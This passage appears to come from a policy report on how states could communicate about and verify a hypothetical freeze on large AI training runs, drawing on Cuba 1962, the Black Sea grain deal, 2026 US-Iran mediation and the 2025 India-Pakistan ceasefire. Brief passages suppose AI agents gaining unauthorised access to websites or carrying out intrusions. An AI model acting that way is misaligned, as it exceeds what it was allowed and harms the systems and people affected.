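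A separate military agreement has also moved slowly. In September, China's Foreign Ministry said China and the US had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, the South China Morning Post reported that the two militaries were working to finalise a memorandum on accident prevention, but that progress was slow amid differing views within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December.

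### What would trigger a message, and who would answer it

Officials have described the channel as covering "serious" incidents and threats to national security, but they have not publicly defined either. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

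Paul Triolo, the technology policy specialist who called for domestic reporting rules, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds would produce very different numbers of messages. An agent that entered a minor government website might require a message under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

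Triolo also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, suggests that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems. These suggestions come from outside the two governments, neither of which has published a staffing plan or a procedure for following up a warning.

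The channel is poorly suited to handling a suspected breach of the freeze. The AI passages in the September statements mention incidents, risks and benefits, but not compute limits, declarations or inspections. A prohibited training run does no immediate physical damage, so it might never qualify as an incident. Washington and Beijing could extend the channel to cover a freeze, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

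### One alarm, five messages

In the following exchange, A and B have already agreed on a freeze and a procedure for using their direct line. A's sensors at a declared 200,000-chip site in B raise an alarm on day 4. If a new run began on day 1, it will reach 10^26 FLOP on day 14. The days in the table are invented to show how quickly the available time could run out.

| Day | Message | Who has to prepare or answer it | What a voice call lacks |
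|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Alarm: A names the site and the hours in question | Duty officers | Little, apart from a written record |
| 4 | Request for clarification: A asks which jobs ran and asks B to preserve the logs | Engineers who know what records exist | A precise list that both sides can consult |
| 5 | Evidence: A sends its power readings | Analysts on both sides | A data link, and proof that nobody has altered the file |
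| 7 | Reply: B says that the site was processing documents in bulk, and lists the jobs | The data centre's operator, through B's government | A data link, and a way to check the list |
| 8 | Inspection request: A asks to send a team | An official who can open the site | Little, since this is mainly a political decision |

An ordinary telephone is not enough for the third message. A meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 in a day. An officer would need 48 hours to read them aloud at one per second, but a computer could send them in a file of less than a megabyte.

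B also has to know that the file came from A's government and that nobody changed it on the way. A digital signature can show both. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A and B would have to exchange public keys before the crisis, preferably in person. Voice calls need authentication too, since software can now imitate a particular person's voice. But a signature doesn't show that a message is true, so B's government could still sign a false list of jobs.

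If the data link failed, A could still calculate a hash of its evidence and read it to B over the telephone in about a minute. When the file arrived later, B could check that it had the same hash, which would show that A had not changed the evidence after hearing B's explanation.

The fourth message takes longest because B's government has to get the records from a company. A can then compare the list with the hashes that the operator sent when the jobs ran, and ask for a few jobs to be rerun. Both sides will want to withhold some information, since A's full evidence might identify any informant who helped interpret the readings, and B's list might reveal military work. Triolo told VOA that how long an incident channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information, and a verification channel would have to protect much more of it.

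If inspectors enter on day 10, they have four days to find the run and get it stopped. If B had taken four days longer to reply, they would have arrived on day 14, just as the run reached the limit. A could ask for an inspection and for records at the same time, but B would receive a demand for access before it had a chance to explain. It might be better to keep a team of inspectors near the largest sites throughout the freeze, so that they lose no time to travel and visas.

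### Bilateral lines when three states are involved

A direct line connects two parties, but the hypothetical freeze has three. If the suspicious chips are in C, A has to speak to C about access and to B about its company. B and C will also want to speak to each other. For n states, the number of separate lines is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Linking every pair of states directly takes three lines for three states and would take 36 for the nine states that have nuclear weapons. Keeping the messages consistent is a much bigger problem than the cost of equipment. State A might tell State B that it suspects one company and tell State C that it suspects several, or a translator might change a date. C might stop the run and inform only A, leaving B to believe that A was still preparing a response.

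The parties could reduce these errors by giving each alarm a reference number and sending everyone the same signed text. A shared network would make this easier. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has proposed one called CATALINK to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Its designers want to use simple devices with designs that governments could inspect for themselves. If some networks failed, messages could take other routes.

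A system like CATALINK would suit the alarm and the acknowledgement because both are short. Power readings or lists of jobs would need a separate data link. Governments might also resist sending every suspicion to every party, because B would find it harder to stop a run quietly once C knew about it. CATALINK is still a proposal, so there is no record of how governments would use it in a crisis.

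### What military officers can settle

Commanders have advantages over economic officials in a confrontation because they run operations centres at all hours and can order their own forces to hold back. If A's military saw unusual activity at a data centre on one of B's bases, a commander in B might be able to stop the work within minutes.

But most large clusters belong to companies, so a general asked about one has to find the ministry that regulates it, and the ministry then has to ask the operator. Secrecy slows this further, because the officers may be unable to show a classified message to the engineers who understand the equipment, who may in turn be unable to share their customers' data.

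An incident in February 2018 showed what can go wrong with the Syrian line. A force allied with the Syrian government advanced on a position near Khasham where American troops were working with local fighters, and American officers contacted the Russians. The Russian command assured them that the attackers were not its people, according to later Senate testimony by the US defence secretary, James Mattis. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of the force, which included Russian contractors from the Wagner Group, a private military company. The Russians had answered the call, but their answer covered only the troops that their command acknowledged as its own.

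An AI company could cause the same misunderstanding even if no one lied. If Beijing had asked the Pentagon in July 2026 whether the US military was behind an intrusion by autonomous agents, an officer could have checked and truthfully said no while an American company's agents continued the intrusion. The officer could have helped by adding that the answer covered only military systems and that a civilian office was asking the companies. Officers could also use military channels to give assurances about their own forces' actions, for example that an order to disconnect a data centre was not preparation for an attack.

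## Third parties as messengers and inspectors

An officer in State B can vouch only for the forces he commands, and State A has little reason to believe him even about those. A government or organisation outside the dispute may be able to provide what a direct line between the two states cannot, such as an inspector whom B will let in. Diplomats use the word "mediator" for almost any such outsider, so it covers several jobs that need different abilities.

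### Four jobs that look like one

- A messenger carries proposals and replies between governments that will not talk to each other. It needs access to both leaders, and discretion.
- A proposer drafts terms that each side can accept without appearing to give in to the other.
- An inspector finds out whether the parties are keeping their promises. It needs technical skill and permission to enter.
- A guarantor undertakes to respond if someone breaks the agreement. It needs the power to do so, and both sides have to believe that it would.

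In the 30-day freeze, State C could deliver a message from A within an hour without knowing what a training run is, but it would need that knowledge to inspect a data centre. The table shows who carried messages and who inspected in three confrontations.

| | Cuba, 1962 | Black Sea, 2022–23 | US-Iran war, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | UN Secretary-General, alongside direct letters | UN and Turkey | Pakistan, joined by Qatar |
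| Proposer | UN Secretary-General, among others | UN and Turkey | Pakistan and Qatar |
| Inspector | US ships and aircraft | Joint teams from all four participants | Planned, but no published findings |
| Guarantor | None | None | None |

### When a government believes a mediator

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) concludes that a mediator should not be neutral when performing one common task, telling a government that its opponent will fight rather than give way. The government has to believe the warning, and a mediator that cares only about peace has a reason to give it whether or not it is true.

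Suppose A wants to inspect a military data centre in B. It can demand full entry or settle for the site's records. Full entry is worth 70 to A, the records are worth 50, and a collapse of the freeze is worth 30. The mediator has spoken privately with B and judges it to be either firm or flexible. A firm B would refuse full entry 90% of the time and let the freeze collapse, and a flexible B would do so 10% of the time. Demanding full entry is therefore worth

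0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 if B is flexible

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 = 34 if B is firm

If B is firm in 40% of cases and A has no advice it can trust, making the demand gives A an average payoff of 53.2. A gets only 50 without the demand, so it makes the demand, and the freeze collapses 42% of the time. With honest advice, A would make the demand only when B was flexible. The risk of collapse would fall to 6%, and A's average payoff would rise to 59.6.

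A mediator that wants only to save the freeze will never give this honest advice. Even a flexible B sometimes refuses, so the mediator always says that B is firm. A expects this and ignores it, and the risk stays at 42%. A mediator that also wants A to do well will admit that B is flexible as long as

b × (66 − 50) > c × 0.1

where b is how much the mediator values each point that A gains and c is what a collapse would cost the mediator. If c is 100, b has to be more than 0.625. These numbers are invented, and the example is simpler than Kydd's model, but the reasoning is his: A believes a friend who tells it to back down.

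Other theorists disagree about how much bias matters. In the *Biased Mediation* model, the parties accept a partisan mediator only if its bias is not too strong, but the degree of bias does not affect an accepted mediator's success. Some scholars value partisan mediators because they can make their own side keep its promises. The example above also leaves out the damage to reputation that a frequent mediator, such as the UN, would risk if governments caught it exaggerating.

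The same suspicion applies to inspectors. If reporting a violation might restart a war, an inspector who wants peace above all has a reason to overlook it. A friend of B also has a reason to overlook B's violations, while a friend of A might exaggerate them. A finding is most persuasive when it goes against the inspector's known interest, for example when B's ally reports that B cheated. But Kydd's argument concerns statements that nobody can check. The inspector's motives matter much less if it hands over signed power readings, or records that the other side's engineers can rerun.

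### Cuba, 1962

President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba on 22 October 1962, after American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites there. Two days later U Thant, the acting UN Secretary-General, asked Khrushchev to suspend arms shipments to Cuba and Kennedy to suspend the quarantine, both for two to three weeks. Khrushchev accepted, but Kennedy did not, because work on the missile sites would have continued. Both leaders agreed to U Thant's second request, which was to keep their ships apart.

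*Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) recounts Kennedy's remark that Thant had put the world deeply in his debt. It also reproduces a 1963 statement to senators in which Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, said that Thant's intervention had led to the diversion of the Soviet ships. That probably gives Thant too much credit, since later research in Soviet archives indicates that Khrushchev had ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back before Thant's appeal reached him. The appeal may mainly have given Khrushchev a respectable reason for a decision he had already made.

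On 28 October Khrushchev promised, without asking Cuba, to remove the missiles and let the UN verify their removal. Thant flew to Havana two days later but could not persuade Fidel Castro to allow any form of UN verification, according to the U.S. State Department's *Circular telegram 807, October 31*. In the telegram, the department told American diplomats to ask other governments to press Castro. Castro was furious with Khrushchev for making the commitment and also ruled out UN flights over Cuba, as the State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1* records. But he told Thant that the UN could inspect on the high seas.

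Thant then proposed that the Red Cross inspect Soviet ships on their way to Cuba. The Soviet diplomat Kuznetsov (1962) cabled Moscow that Thant thought the inspections would have to happen on the open sea, not in Cuban ports. Both superpowers agreed at first. The inspections never took place, but the proposal kept the talks going while the missiles were being loaded.

In the end the Americans did the checking themselves. Their ships and aircraft came close to the departing Soviet vessels, whose crews pulled back canvas covers so the Americans could photograph the missiles on deck. Soviet officials had said there were 42. On 20 November Kennedy announced that the inspection at sea had confirmed the Soviet number, which was close to the American estimate.

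This worked because a missile is too big to hide on deck and the ships had to cross international waters, outside Castro's control. But the count covered only what left Cuba, and nobody inspected the abandoned sites on the ground. US officials did not know that Soviet forces still had nearly 100 smaller nuclear warheads on the island, which they did not remove until December.

The freeze could also face Castro's objection. A and B might agree that inspectors should enter data centres in State C, and C might refuse because nobody had consulted it. Thant had the alternative of inspection on the open sea, but there is no obvious equivalent for a data centre in C.

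### The Black Sea Grain Initiative, 2022–23

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia blocked Ukraine's Black Sea ports. The UN and Turkey negotiated an agreement to let grain ships through. On 22 July, Russia and Ukraine each signed a separate copy with the UN and Turkey in Istanbul, so neither had to put its name beside the other's.

The agreement set up a Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, staffed by Russians, Ukrainians, Turks and UN officials. Ships stopped near the Turkish straits on the way to Ukraine and again on the way back. Teams from all four delegations boarded them to look for unauthorised cargo and people, in practice to make sure that no weapons reached Ukraine. Russia's own inspectors saw the hold, so Russia did not have to trust a Ukrainian or UN report.

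The first test came a day after the signing, when missiles hit the port of Odesa. Turkey's defence minister said the Russians had told him they had nothing to do with it. The next day, Russia's foreign ministry acknowledged the strike and said the target was military. The inspectors had no part in establishing who was responsible, because their job was to search ships.

By the UN's count, the initiative moved nearly 33 million tonnes of food in just over 1,000 voyages from Ukrainian ports. But the joint teams were easy to slow down because every delegation had to take part. They completed more than ten inspections a day in October 2022 and about half as many in January 2023, while ships queued off Turkey. Ukraine and the United States blamed Russia, which denied delaying the work deliberately. Monthly exports fell from 4.2 million tonnes in October to 1.3 million in May, and the UN complained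 about the slow inspections and the exclusion of one of the three ports.

Russia first suspended its participation in the Black Sea grain deal on 29 October 2022, after an attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. The UN and Turkey staffed the inspections without Russia, ships kept sailing, and Russia returned four days later. It withdrew permanently on 17 July 2023, saying that the UN had not kept a parallel promise to ease Russian food and fertiliser exports. The UN could not order Western banks and insurers to do business with Russia, and neither the UN nor Turkey had committed to protecting the ships if Russia withdrew.

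At the October pace, joint teams would need 20 days to visit 200 data centres once, and at the January pace they would need 40 days, which is longer than the freeze. A large data centre would also take longer to search than a grain ship. An agreement on compute could reduce these delays by stating in advance that an inspection goes ahead if one delegation fails to appear, as happened for those four days in 2022.

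### The US-Iran war of 2026

Pakistan became the main messenger between Washington and Tehran after the war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Dawn's *From spiralling war to ceasefire* reports that Pakistan delivered Washington's 15-point proposal to Tehran on 25 March, and that Pakistan's foreign minister confirmed the next day that it was relaying messages. Turkey and Egypt also worked behind the scenes. The Media Line's *How Pakistan Became the Broker of the US-Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that Iran sent its ten-point reply through Pakistani mediators on 6 April. A two-week ceasefire followed on 8 April.

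Pakistan was hardly neutral, since it had signed a defence agreement in 2025 with Saudi Arabia, which Iran was attacking. The analyst Michael Kugelman attributed Pakistan's role to strong ties with all the main players, the White House's trust and China's support, according to Dawn's *Pakistan’s quiet role in US-Iran ceasefire*. This fits Kydd's argument reasonably well, though one case cannot confirm it.

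Pakistan and Qatar also proposed terms. Pakistani mediators handled competing drafts for weeks before a Qatari push helped secure a preliminary deal in June, according to *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* (Sayeed, Mills and colleagues, 2026). When fighting resumed in July, the two mediators suggested that both sides return to their pre-9 July positions as a first step (Hürriyet Daily News, *Mideast diplomacy intensifies after US, Iran halt attacks*).

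It is much less clear that anyone checked compliance. The version of the June memorandum that an American official read to reporters promised an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance but did not describe it (Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US*). At talks in Switzerland that ended on 22 June, the parties agreed to create a working group on monitoring and dispute resolution, a direct line about shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and a committee to oversee the process, according to the mediators' statement in PortNews' *Qatar and Pakistan say Iran-US talks create line for safe Hormuz passage*. The prime ministers of Pakistan and Qatar were to sit on that committee (Mehr News' *Iran-US technical talks concluded, deal advancing*). The mediators would also help run a "de-confliction cell" for the ceasefire in Lebanon.

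The United States resumed strikes on 7 July, 15 days after the talks ended. News reports describe plans for these bodies but mention no finding by any of them about who had broken the agreement. Washington accused Iran of firing on commercial ships, and Tehran said Washington had continuously violated its obligations (Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026)). Journalists at The New York Times publicly tallied the violations instead, and concluded on 25 July that the parties had violated nearly all 14 points, according to The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026).

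An inspector might have settled some of the dispute. In June, Iran's own negotiator confirmed that the United States had issued a licence for Iranian oil sales, according to Mehr News. In August, Tehran Times' *60 days after the MoU* listed oil waivers among the promises Washington had never kept. Washington may have withdrawn the licence between those dates, but a dated record from an agreed monitor would have shown when. The newspaper also wrote that the deal required Israel to leave southern Lebanon, whereas the American version contains only a general commitment to Lebanon's territorial integrity. A mediator could at least have published one authoritative text.

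The memorandum did name an experienced inspector for nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was to supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium. In late June Trump said that Iran had accepted inspections "long into the future", while Tehran said it had decided nothing about IAEA access (Sim (2026), in *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*). As of mid-November, inspectors had not visited the bombed sites since June 2025, and the agency did not know what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war had ended for good, and suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

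His suspicion is a wartime version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a visit that showed where the uranium was would also show which bunkers had survived. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Москва, Тегеран и Пекин назвали условие для возобновления работы МАГАТЭ в Иране* reports that Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that full inspections could resume only after hostilities and threats had ended. Under the memorandum, the UN Security Council would have endorsed a final deal, but Russia, China and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the Council would be a doubtful guarantor.

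Third parties kept carrying messages after the agreement ended. Iran's foreign minister said on 26 November that Qatar and Pakistan were still passing ideas between the two sides (The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM* (2026)).

### Why a cluster is harder to inspect than a ship

The inspectors in 1962 and 2022 were looking for objects they could see. A naval officer could count missiles on a ship's deck, and an inspector could open a grain ship's hatch to check the hold for weapons. But an inspector walking through a data centre sees the same racks whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a prohibited model.

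The ships also had to pass a known place, but a finished model does not. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10^12 parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Shipping a missile home removed it from Cuba, whereas a company that hands over a copy of a model can keep the original. The Soviet Union would have needed weeks and another convoy to put its missiles back, but engineers can restart a paused training run from saved parameters.

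The evidence is also harder for outsiders to judge than a photograph of a missile, which foreign ministers and newspaper readers could understand. Only engineers can interpret a failed rerun, and they would first have to rule out rounding errors and software faults, so everyone else would have to take their word for it.

Chips themselves, like the missiles in Cuba, could be shipped out and counted. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-chip cluster weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, a small cargo for a grain ship. If B refused to admit inspectors, it could send the servers, or just the network switches that link them, to a neutral port for counting. Nobody has proposed this in detail. Removing the equipment would take the cluster out of service, and, as in Cuba, the count would cover only what had left, not what remained, which might include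 spare switches.

### Who could do it for compute

A messenger for a compute freeze needs no special skill beyond passing on technical files unchanged. Choosing an inspector is harder, because no existing body clearly combines technical skill, access and the trust of both sides.

The IAEA has long experience using seals and cameras in countries that are suspicious of inspectors, but it would have to hire people who understand AI chips. Wilkinson and colleagues find that international institutions generally lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI, and would prefer to give national AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. Those institutes have suitable experts, but each belongs to a government, and Beijing might see a British team as no more neutral than an American one. Chip makers and cloud companies know the most about the machines, but they also earn money from them and from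 the customers who use them.

No single body has everything these inspections require, but the parties could assemble a team that does. A neutral state could employ engineers from several countries, let A and B each reject individuals, and give the team instruments that both sides had tested beforehand. The team would need only modest expertise to check sealed shutdowns and count chips. Reruns would require a facility like the jointly verified data centre, which nobody could build during the crisis.

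The countries best placed to mediate may also have their own interest in AI chips. In December 2026 Vice President Vance met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to coordinate American messages to Iran, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Washington had turned down the Emirates' earlier offers to arrange contacts. The Emirates are building large AI data centres and need American export licences for the best chips.

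Suppose State C mediates the freeze and also hosts the suspicious cluster. C can inspect faster than anyone else because it can read the meters and customer records without asking permission. But it also has a motive to find nothing, because its operators would lose the rent if they cut off the tenant. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips bring in $144 million a month. State A would be right to doubt C's assurance that the chips were only serving customers. It could put more weight on an announcement that C had found and stopped a prohibited run, since stopping it would cost C money.

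Buying chips gives C a different conflict of interest. If C is waiting for an export licence from A, B will suspect that C accused it to get the licence. C's word would then be doubtful whether it cleared B or accused it. It makes sense for C to supply the access and the raw records and for someone else to interpret them. C could still carry signed messages, because both sides can check the signatures themselves.

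### Using a direct line and a third party together

| | Direct channel | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for a short message, if the other side answers | Slower, because someone has to relay each message, but may work when the parties refuse to talk |
| Confidentiality | Only the two governments see the message | Another government learns of the suspicion, though it can keep an informant's name from the accused |
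| Expertise | Each side's engineers can question the other's | Depends on whom the third party employs |
| Credibility | Each side judges its own case | Better, if the third party saw the evidence itself and has no stake in the result |

Relaying messages through a mediator takes time that monitors may not have. In the five-message exchange about the 200,000-chip site, inspectors entered on day 10, four days before the run would reach the limit. If a mediator carried all five messages and added 12 hours to each, the inspectors would enter halfway through day 12, with a day and a half left. Negotiating through a mediator is slower still. The ceasefire came two weeks after the American proposal of 25 March, which is as long as the run takes to finish.

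Mediation does not prevent misunderstandings about the talks themselves. *Behind the denials* (Vujanovic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Washington and Tehran gave conflicting accounts of their negotiations while intermediaries kept the talks going.

A and B could therefore use both a direct line and a third party. A would send the alarm to B over the direct line and, at the same time, deposit a hash of its evidence with the third party. B would have a day or two to explain, and the matter would end if its answer satisfied A. The third party would learn that A had raised an alarm and when, but not which site or company it concerned, so B could still stop a run quietly.

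If it did not, or if B never replied, A would give the full evidence to the third party, which could use the hash to confirm that A had not altered it. Inspectors already stationed near the site would go in under terms both sides had accepted before the freeze. They would report the same facts to A and B at the same time: whether the seals were intact, how many chips were running, and whether the sampled jobs matched the declaration. B would find it easier to admit the inspectors if their report did not assign blame, just as Russia found it easier to accept the OSCE monitors in Ukraine because their reports did not.

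The June 2026 arrangement was similar, with a direct line for the Strait of Hormuz and a mediated cell for Lebanon. But the parties agreed on it only after signing the memorandum, and fighting resumed about two weeks later. A 30-day freeze would leave no more time than that.

The inspector should probably not also be the guarantor. If its report automatically triggered sanctions or a military response, both sides would press it to change its findings, and an inspector afraid of starting a war might soften them without being asked. A separate guarantor, such as a group of states that sell chips or host data centres, could promise to suspend sales and rentals to a state that refused inspection. That threat would do little to deter a country that makes its own chips and keeps them within its borders.

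## Disputes over who brokered de-escalation

Governments that use a direct line and outside messengers at the same time may later disagree about which channel produced the agreement. India, Pakistan and the United States still disagree about the ceasefire of 10 May 2025, which ended four days of fighting between the two nuclear-armed neighbours. India had struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two sides then attacked each other's air bases. India says an Indian and a Pakistani general settled the ceasefire directly, while President Trump says he brokered it.

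The generals were the Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), who run each army's operations and have a hotline to each other.

### 10 May 2025, hour by hour

The times below are in Indian Standard Time, half an hour ahead of Pakistan's. Several come from the Indian foreign ministry's account of 13 May, reported in India Today NE's *India denies Trump’s claim of trade link in ceasefire talks with Pakistan*, and from a briefing by Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, in NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'*. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, added others in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* and Business Today's *'We had not even executed half of our plans'*. For the two announcements, the table gives the latest time each could have become public, based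 on when Lokmat Times' *Marco Rubio confirms ceasefire between India, Pakistan* (2025) and Rediff's *India, Pak agree to full ceasefire from 5 pm today* (2025) reported the news.

| Indian time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | Each side attacks the other's military bases | Both governments |
| Morning | Pakistan's DGMO sends a hotline message asking to talk | Ghai, May 2025 |
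| About 9:30 | Pakistan telephones | Chauhan, August 2026 |
| 10:00 and 13:00 | India launches more strikes | Chauhan, August 2026 |
| 12:37 | Pakistan's High Commission asks the Indian foreign ministry for a call between the DGMOs | Indian foreign ministry, May 2025 |
| 15:35 | The DGMOs speak and agree to stop firing | Indian foreign ministry and Ghai, May 2025 |
| 17:00 | Firing is due to stop | Indian foreign ministry and Ghai, May 2025 |
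| By 18:12 | Trump announces a ceasefire, followed within minutes by Secretary of State Marco Rubio | United States |
| By 18:24 | India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announces the halt | India |
| Late evening | Misri accuses Pakistan of repeated violations | India |

### Three explanations

India's foreign ministry says the DGMOs worked out the date, time and wording in their call, and that Indian strikes on air bases had made Pakistan willing to stop (The Federal's *‘Indus treaty in abeyance until…’*). It acknowledges that Indian and American leaders discussed the fighting but denies that trade came up. It thinks foreign leaders probably passed on India's message that it would stop if Pakistan did. In June 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Trump by telephone that India had never accepted mediation and never would, as TRT World reported.

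Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said on 11 May that his country had "never requested for a ceasefire", according to Dawn's *Pakistan never requested for ceasefire* (2025). He said that India asked first, on the night of 6–7 May, and that Pakistan said it would answer after retaliating, then did so on 10 May at the request of international intermediaries. Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* quotes him as saying that India made the request after 8 and 9 May, so even Pakistan's version leaves the date of the first contact unclear. Pakistan's foreign ministry said several friendly nations had facilitated the ceasefire and described the American role as constructive.

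India and Pakistan may be describing the same first contact. India says it told Pakistan at the start of the operation that it would stop if Pakistan stopped. Indian officials could regard that message as a warning and Pakistani officials as a request for a ceasefire.

Trump credited the ceasefire to "a long night of talks mediated by the United States" when he announced it (Fortune, 2025). Rubio said in *Announcing A U.S.-Brokered Ceasefire Between India And Pakistan* (2025) that he and Vice President Vance had spent 48 hours in contact with senior officials on both sides. Two days after the announcement, Trump said he had offered both countries trade only if they stopped fighting, according to PBS News' *India disputes Trump's claim that U.S. trade incentives led to ceasefire* (2025). By 31 July 2026, he was saying he had threatened each country with a 250% tariff (Zee News' *How did Trump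 announce Operation Sindoor ceasefire before India?*).

The tariff claim is the weakest part of the American account. Neither announcement on 10 May mentioned trade, the claim has changed over time, and India denies it. Trump could still have made the threat, since officials might leave it out of a congratulatory statement.

### Chauhan's version

Chauhan put Pakistan's first call at 9 or 9:30, about three hours before the time the foreign ministry gave for Pakistan's request. Ghai had mentioned a morning hotline message, so Pakistan may have tried the military line first and made a formal request through its diplomats later.

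The two accounts also differ on why the DGMOs did not speak until mid-afternoon. The foreign ministry cited connection problems and the Indian DGMO's availability. Chauhan said India kept Pakistan waiting on purpose because India had carried out less than half of its planned strikes. If he is right, Pakistan waited about six hours to talk, and India attacked twice more in that time. Pakistan's officers could not have known whether the delay was technical or deliberate.

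In a second talk that month, Chauhan said he saw no role for anyone but the DGMOs and suspected that Pakistan had leaked the agreement to Washington, according to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’*. Sushant Singh, in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, objects that Chauhan largely repeated the government's version and dismissed the effect of outside mediation. A leak would explain how Trump could announce the ceasefire before India did, but it would not show what American officials had said to Pakistan before Pakistan first asked to talk.

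### Why more than one account can be true

Neither government disputes that the DGMOs spoke that afternoon or that American officials had been in touch with both sides. These facts are consistent with both outside pressure and a direct military agreement. On 10 May Rubio urged India's foreign minister to "reestablish direct communication", according to FOX6's *India, Pakistan agree to ceasefire deal, Trump says*. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who had also heard from Rubio, said Pakistan would consider stopping if India did. American officials may have helped persuade the two governments to talk, and the generals may then have settled the terms without American involvement.

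India's strikes may also have contributed, as Chauhan and the foreign ministry claim. To judge how much each factor mattered, a historian would need to know what Pakistan's leaders had heard from Washington and what they knew about the damage to their airfields before they first used the hotline. Telephone records could establish the order of events, but they would not show which events influenced the leaders' decisions.

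### Thailand and Cambodia

Thailand and Cambodia went back to war despite having a joint text and outside observers. They had fought along their border for five days in July 2025. On 26 July Trump telephoned both leaders and announced he would make no trade deal with either country while they were fighting. Two days later the leaders met in Putrajaya, Malaysia, and agreed to stop fighting at midnight. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, hosted the meeting as that year's chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

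The joint statement credited Malaysia as host, the United States as co-organiser and China as an active participant. Trump nevertheless claimed to have made peace, and China held its own meeting with both sides in Shanghai on 30 July, where they repeated their commitment to the ceasefire. American pressure is easier to establish here than in the Indian case, because Trump described it publicly before the fighting stopped. His statements don't show how much the pressure mattered compared with Malaysia's efforts or the toll of the war.

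In August, Thailand and Cambodia agreed to admit military attachés from ASEAN states as interim observers. One team worked on each side of the border. On 26 October, the two prime ministers signed a fuller declaration in Kuala Lumpur that provided for a regular ASEAN observer team. Trump and Anwar witnessed the signing.

Thailand suspended the declaration after two weeks, when a landmine injured Thai soldiers on 10 November. Thailand said Cambodian troops had laid the mine recently, while Cambodia blamed mines left over from earlier wars. Large-scale fighting resumed in early December, including Thai air strikes. The observers could report what they found, but neither they nor the witnesses to the declaration had a duty to stop a side that resumed fighting.

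On 12 December Trump announced that both countries had agreed to stop shooting that evening. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said military operations would continue, and they did. The two defence ministers signed a new ceasefire at a border crossing on 27 December, and China hosted both foreign ministers in Yunnan over the following two days. An outsider who relied on Trump's announcement would have counted every Thai strike between 12 and 27 December as a breach of a ceasefire that Thailand did not think it had agreed to.

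### Who holds the text, and who hears a complaint

Monitors can't judge compliance if the parties announce different terms. On 10 May 2025 Rubio said India and Pakistan had agreed to start talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. The same day, according to Dawn, the Indian government said there was "no decision to hold talks on any other issue at any other place". If Pakistan had later accused India of breaking a promise to negotiate, there was no published joint text that could have settled the matter.

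The arrangement's duration was also uncertain. At a press conference on 16 May, a Pakistani journalist said that Dar had described it as lasting until 18 May, and asked why the DGMOs did not make it permanent. Pakistan's foreign ministry spokesman said only that it was holding. On 18 May, the Indian army announced that the arrangement had no expiry date.

The two governments also took their complaints to different parties. *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations* (The Fiji Times, 2025) reported that each side blamed the other for violations on the first night. India accused Pakistan at a late-night press briefing and sent it a hotline message the next day, threatening to respond "fiercely and punitively" to any repetition (*Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding*, The Week, 2025). At the press conference on 16 May, Pakistan called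 on its international partners to "ensure that India honours its commitments" (*Transcript of the Weekly Media Briefing by the Spokesperson*, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). India would not have accepted a complaint made through those partners as part of the agreement, because in its view they had no role in it.

It was equally unclear who had to respond to a breach. Trump and Rubio described American mediation, but neither promised to punish a violator. A government that mistakes a mediator for a guarantor may expect help that nobody has promised.

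Suppose the same confusion arose in the hypothetical freeze. State A and State B agree over a direct line to stop runs above 10^26 FLOP, and State C, which has been carrying messages, announces that it has brokered "an immediate halt to AI training". A firm in B continues a run that will end at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement allows this, but analysts in A who have seen only C's announcement would report a violation.

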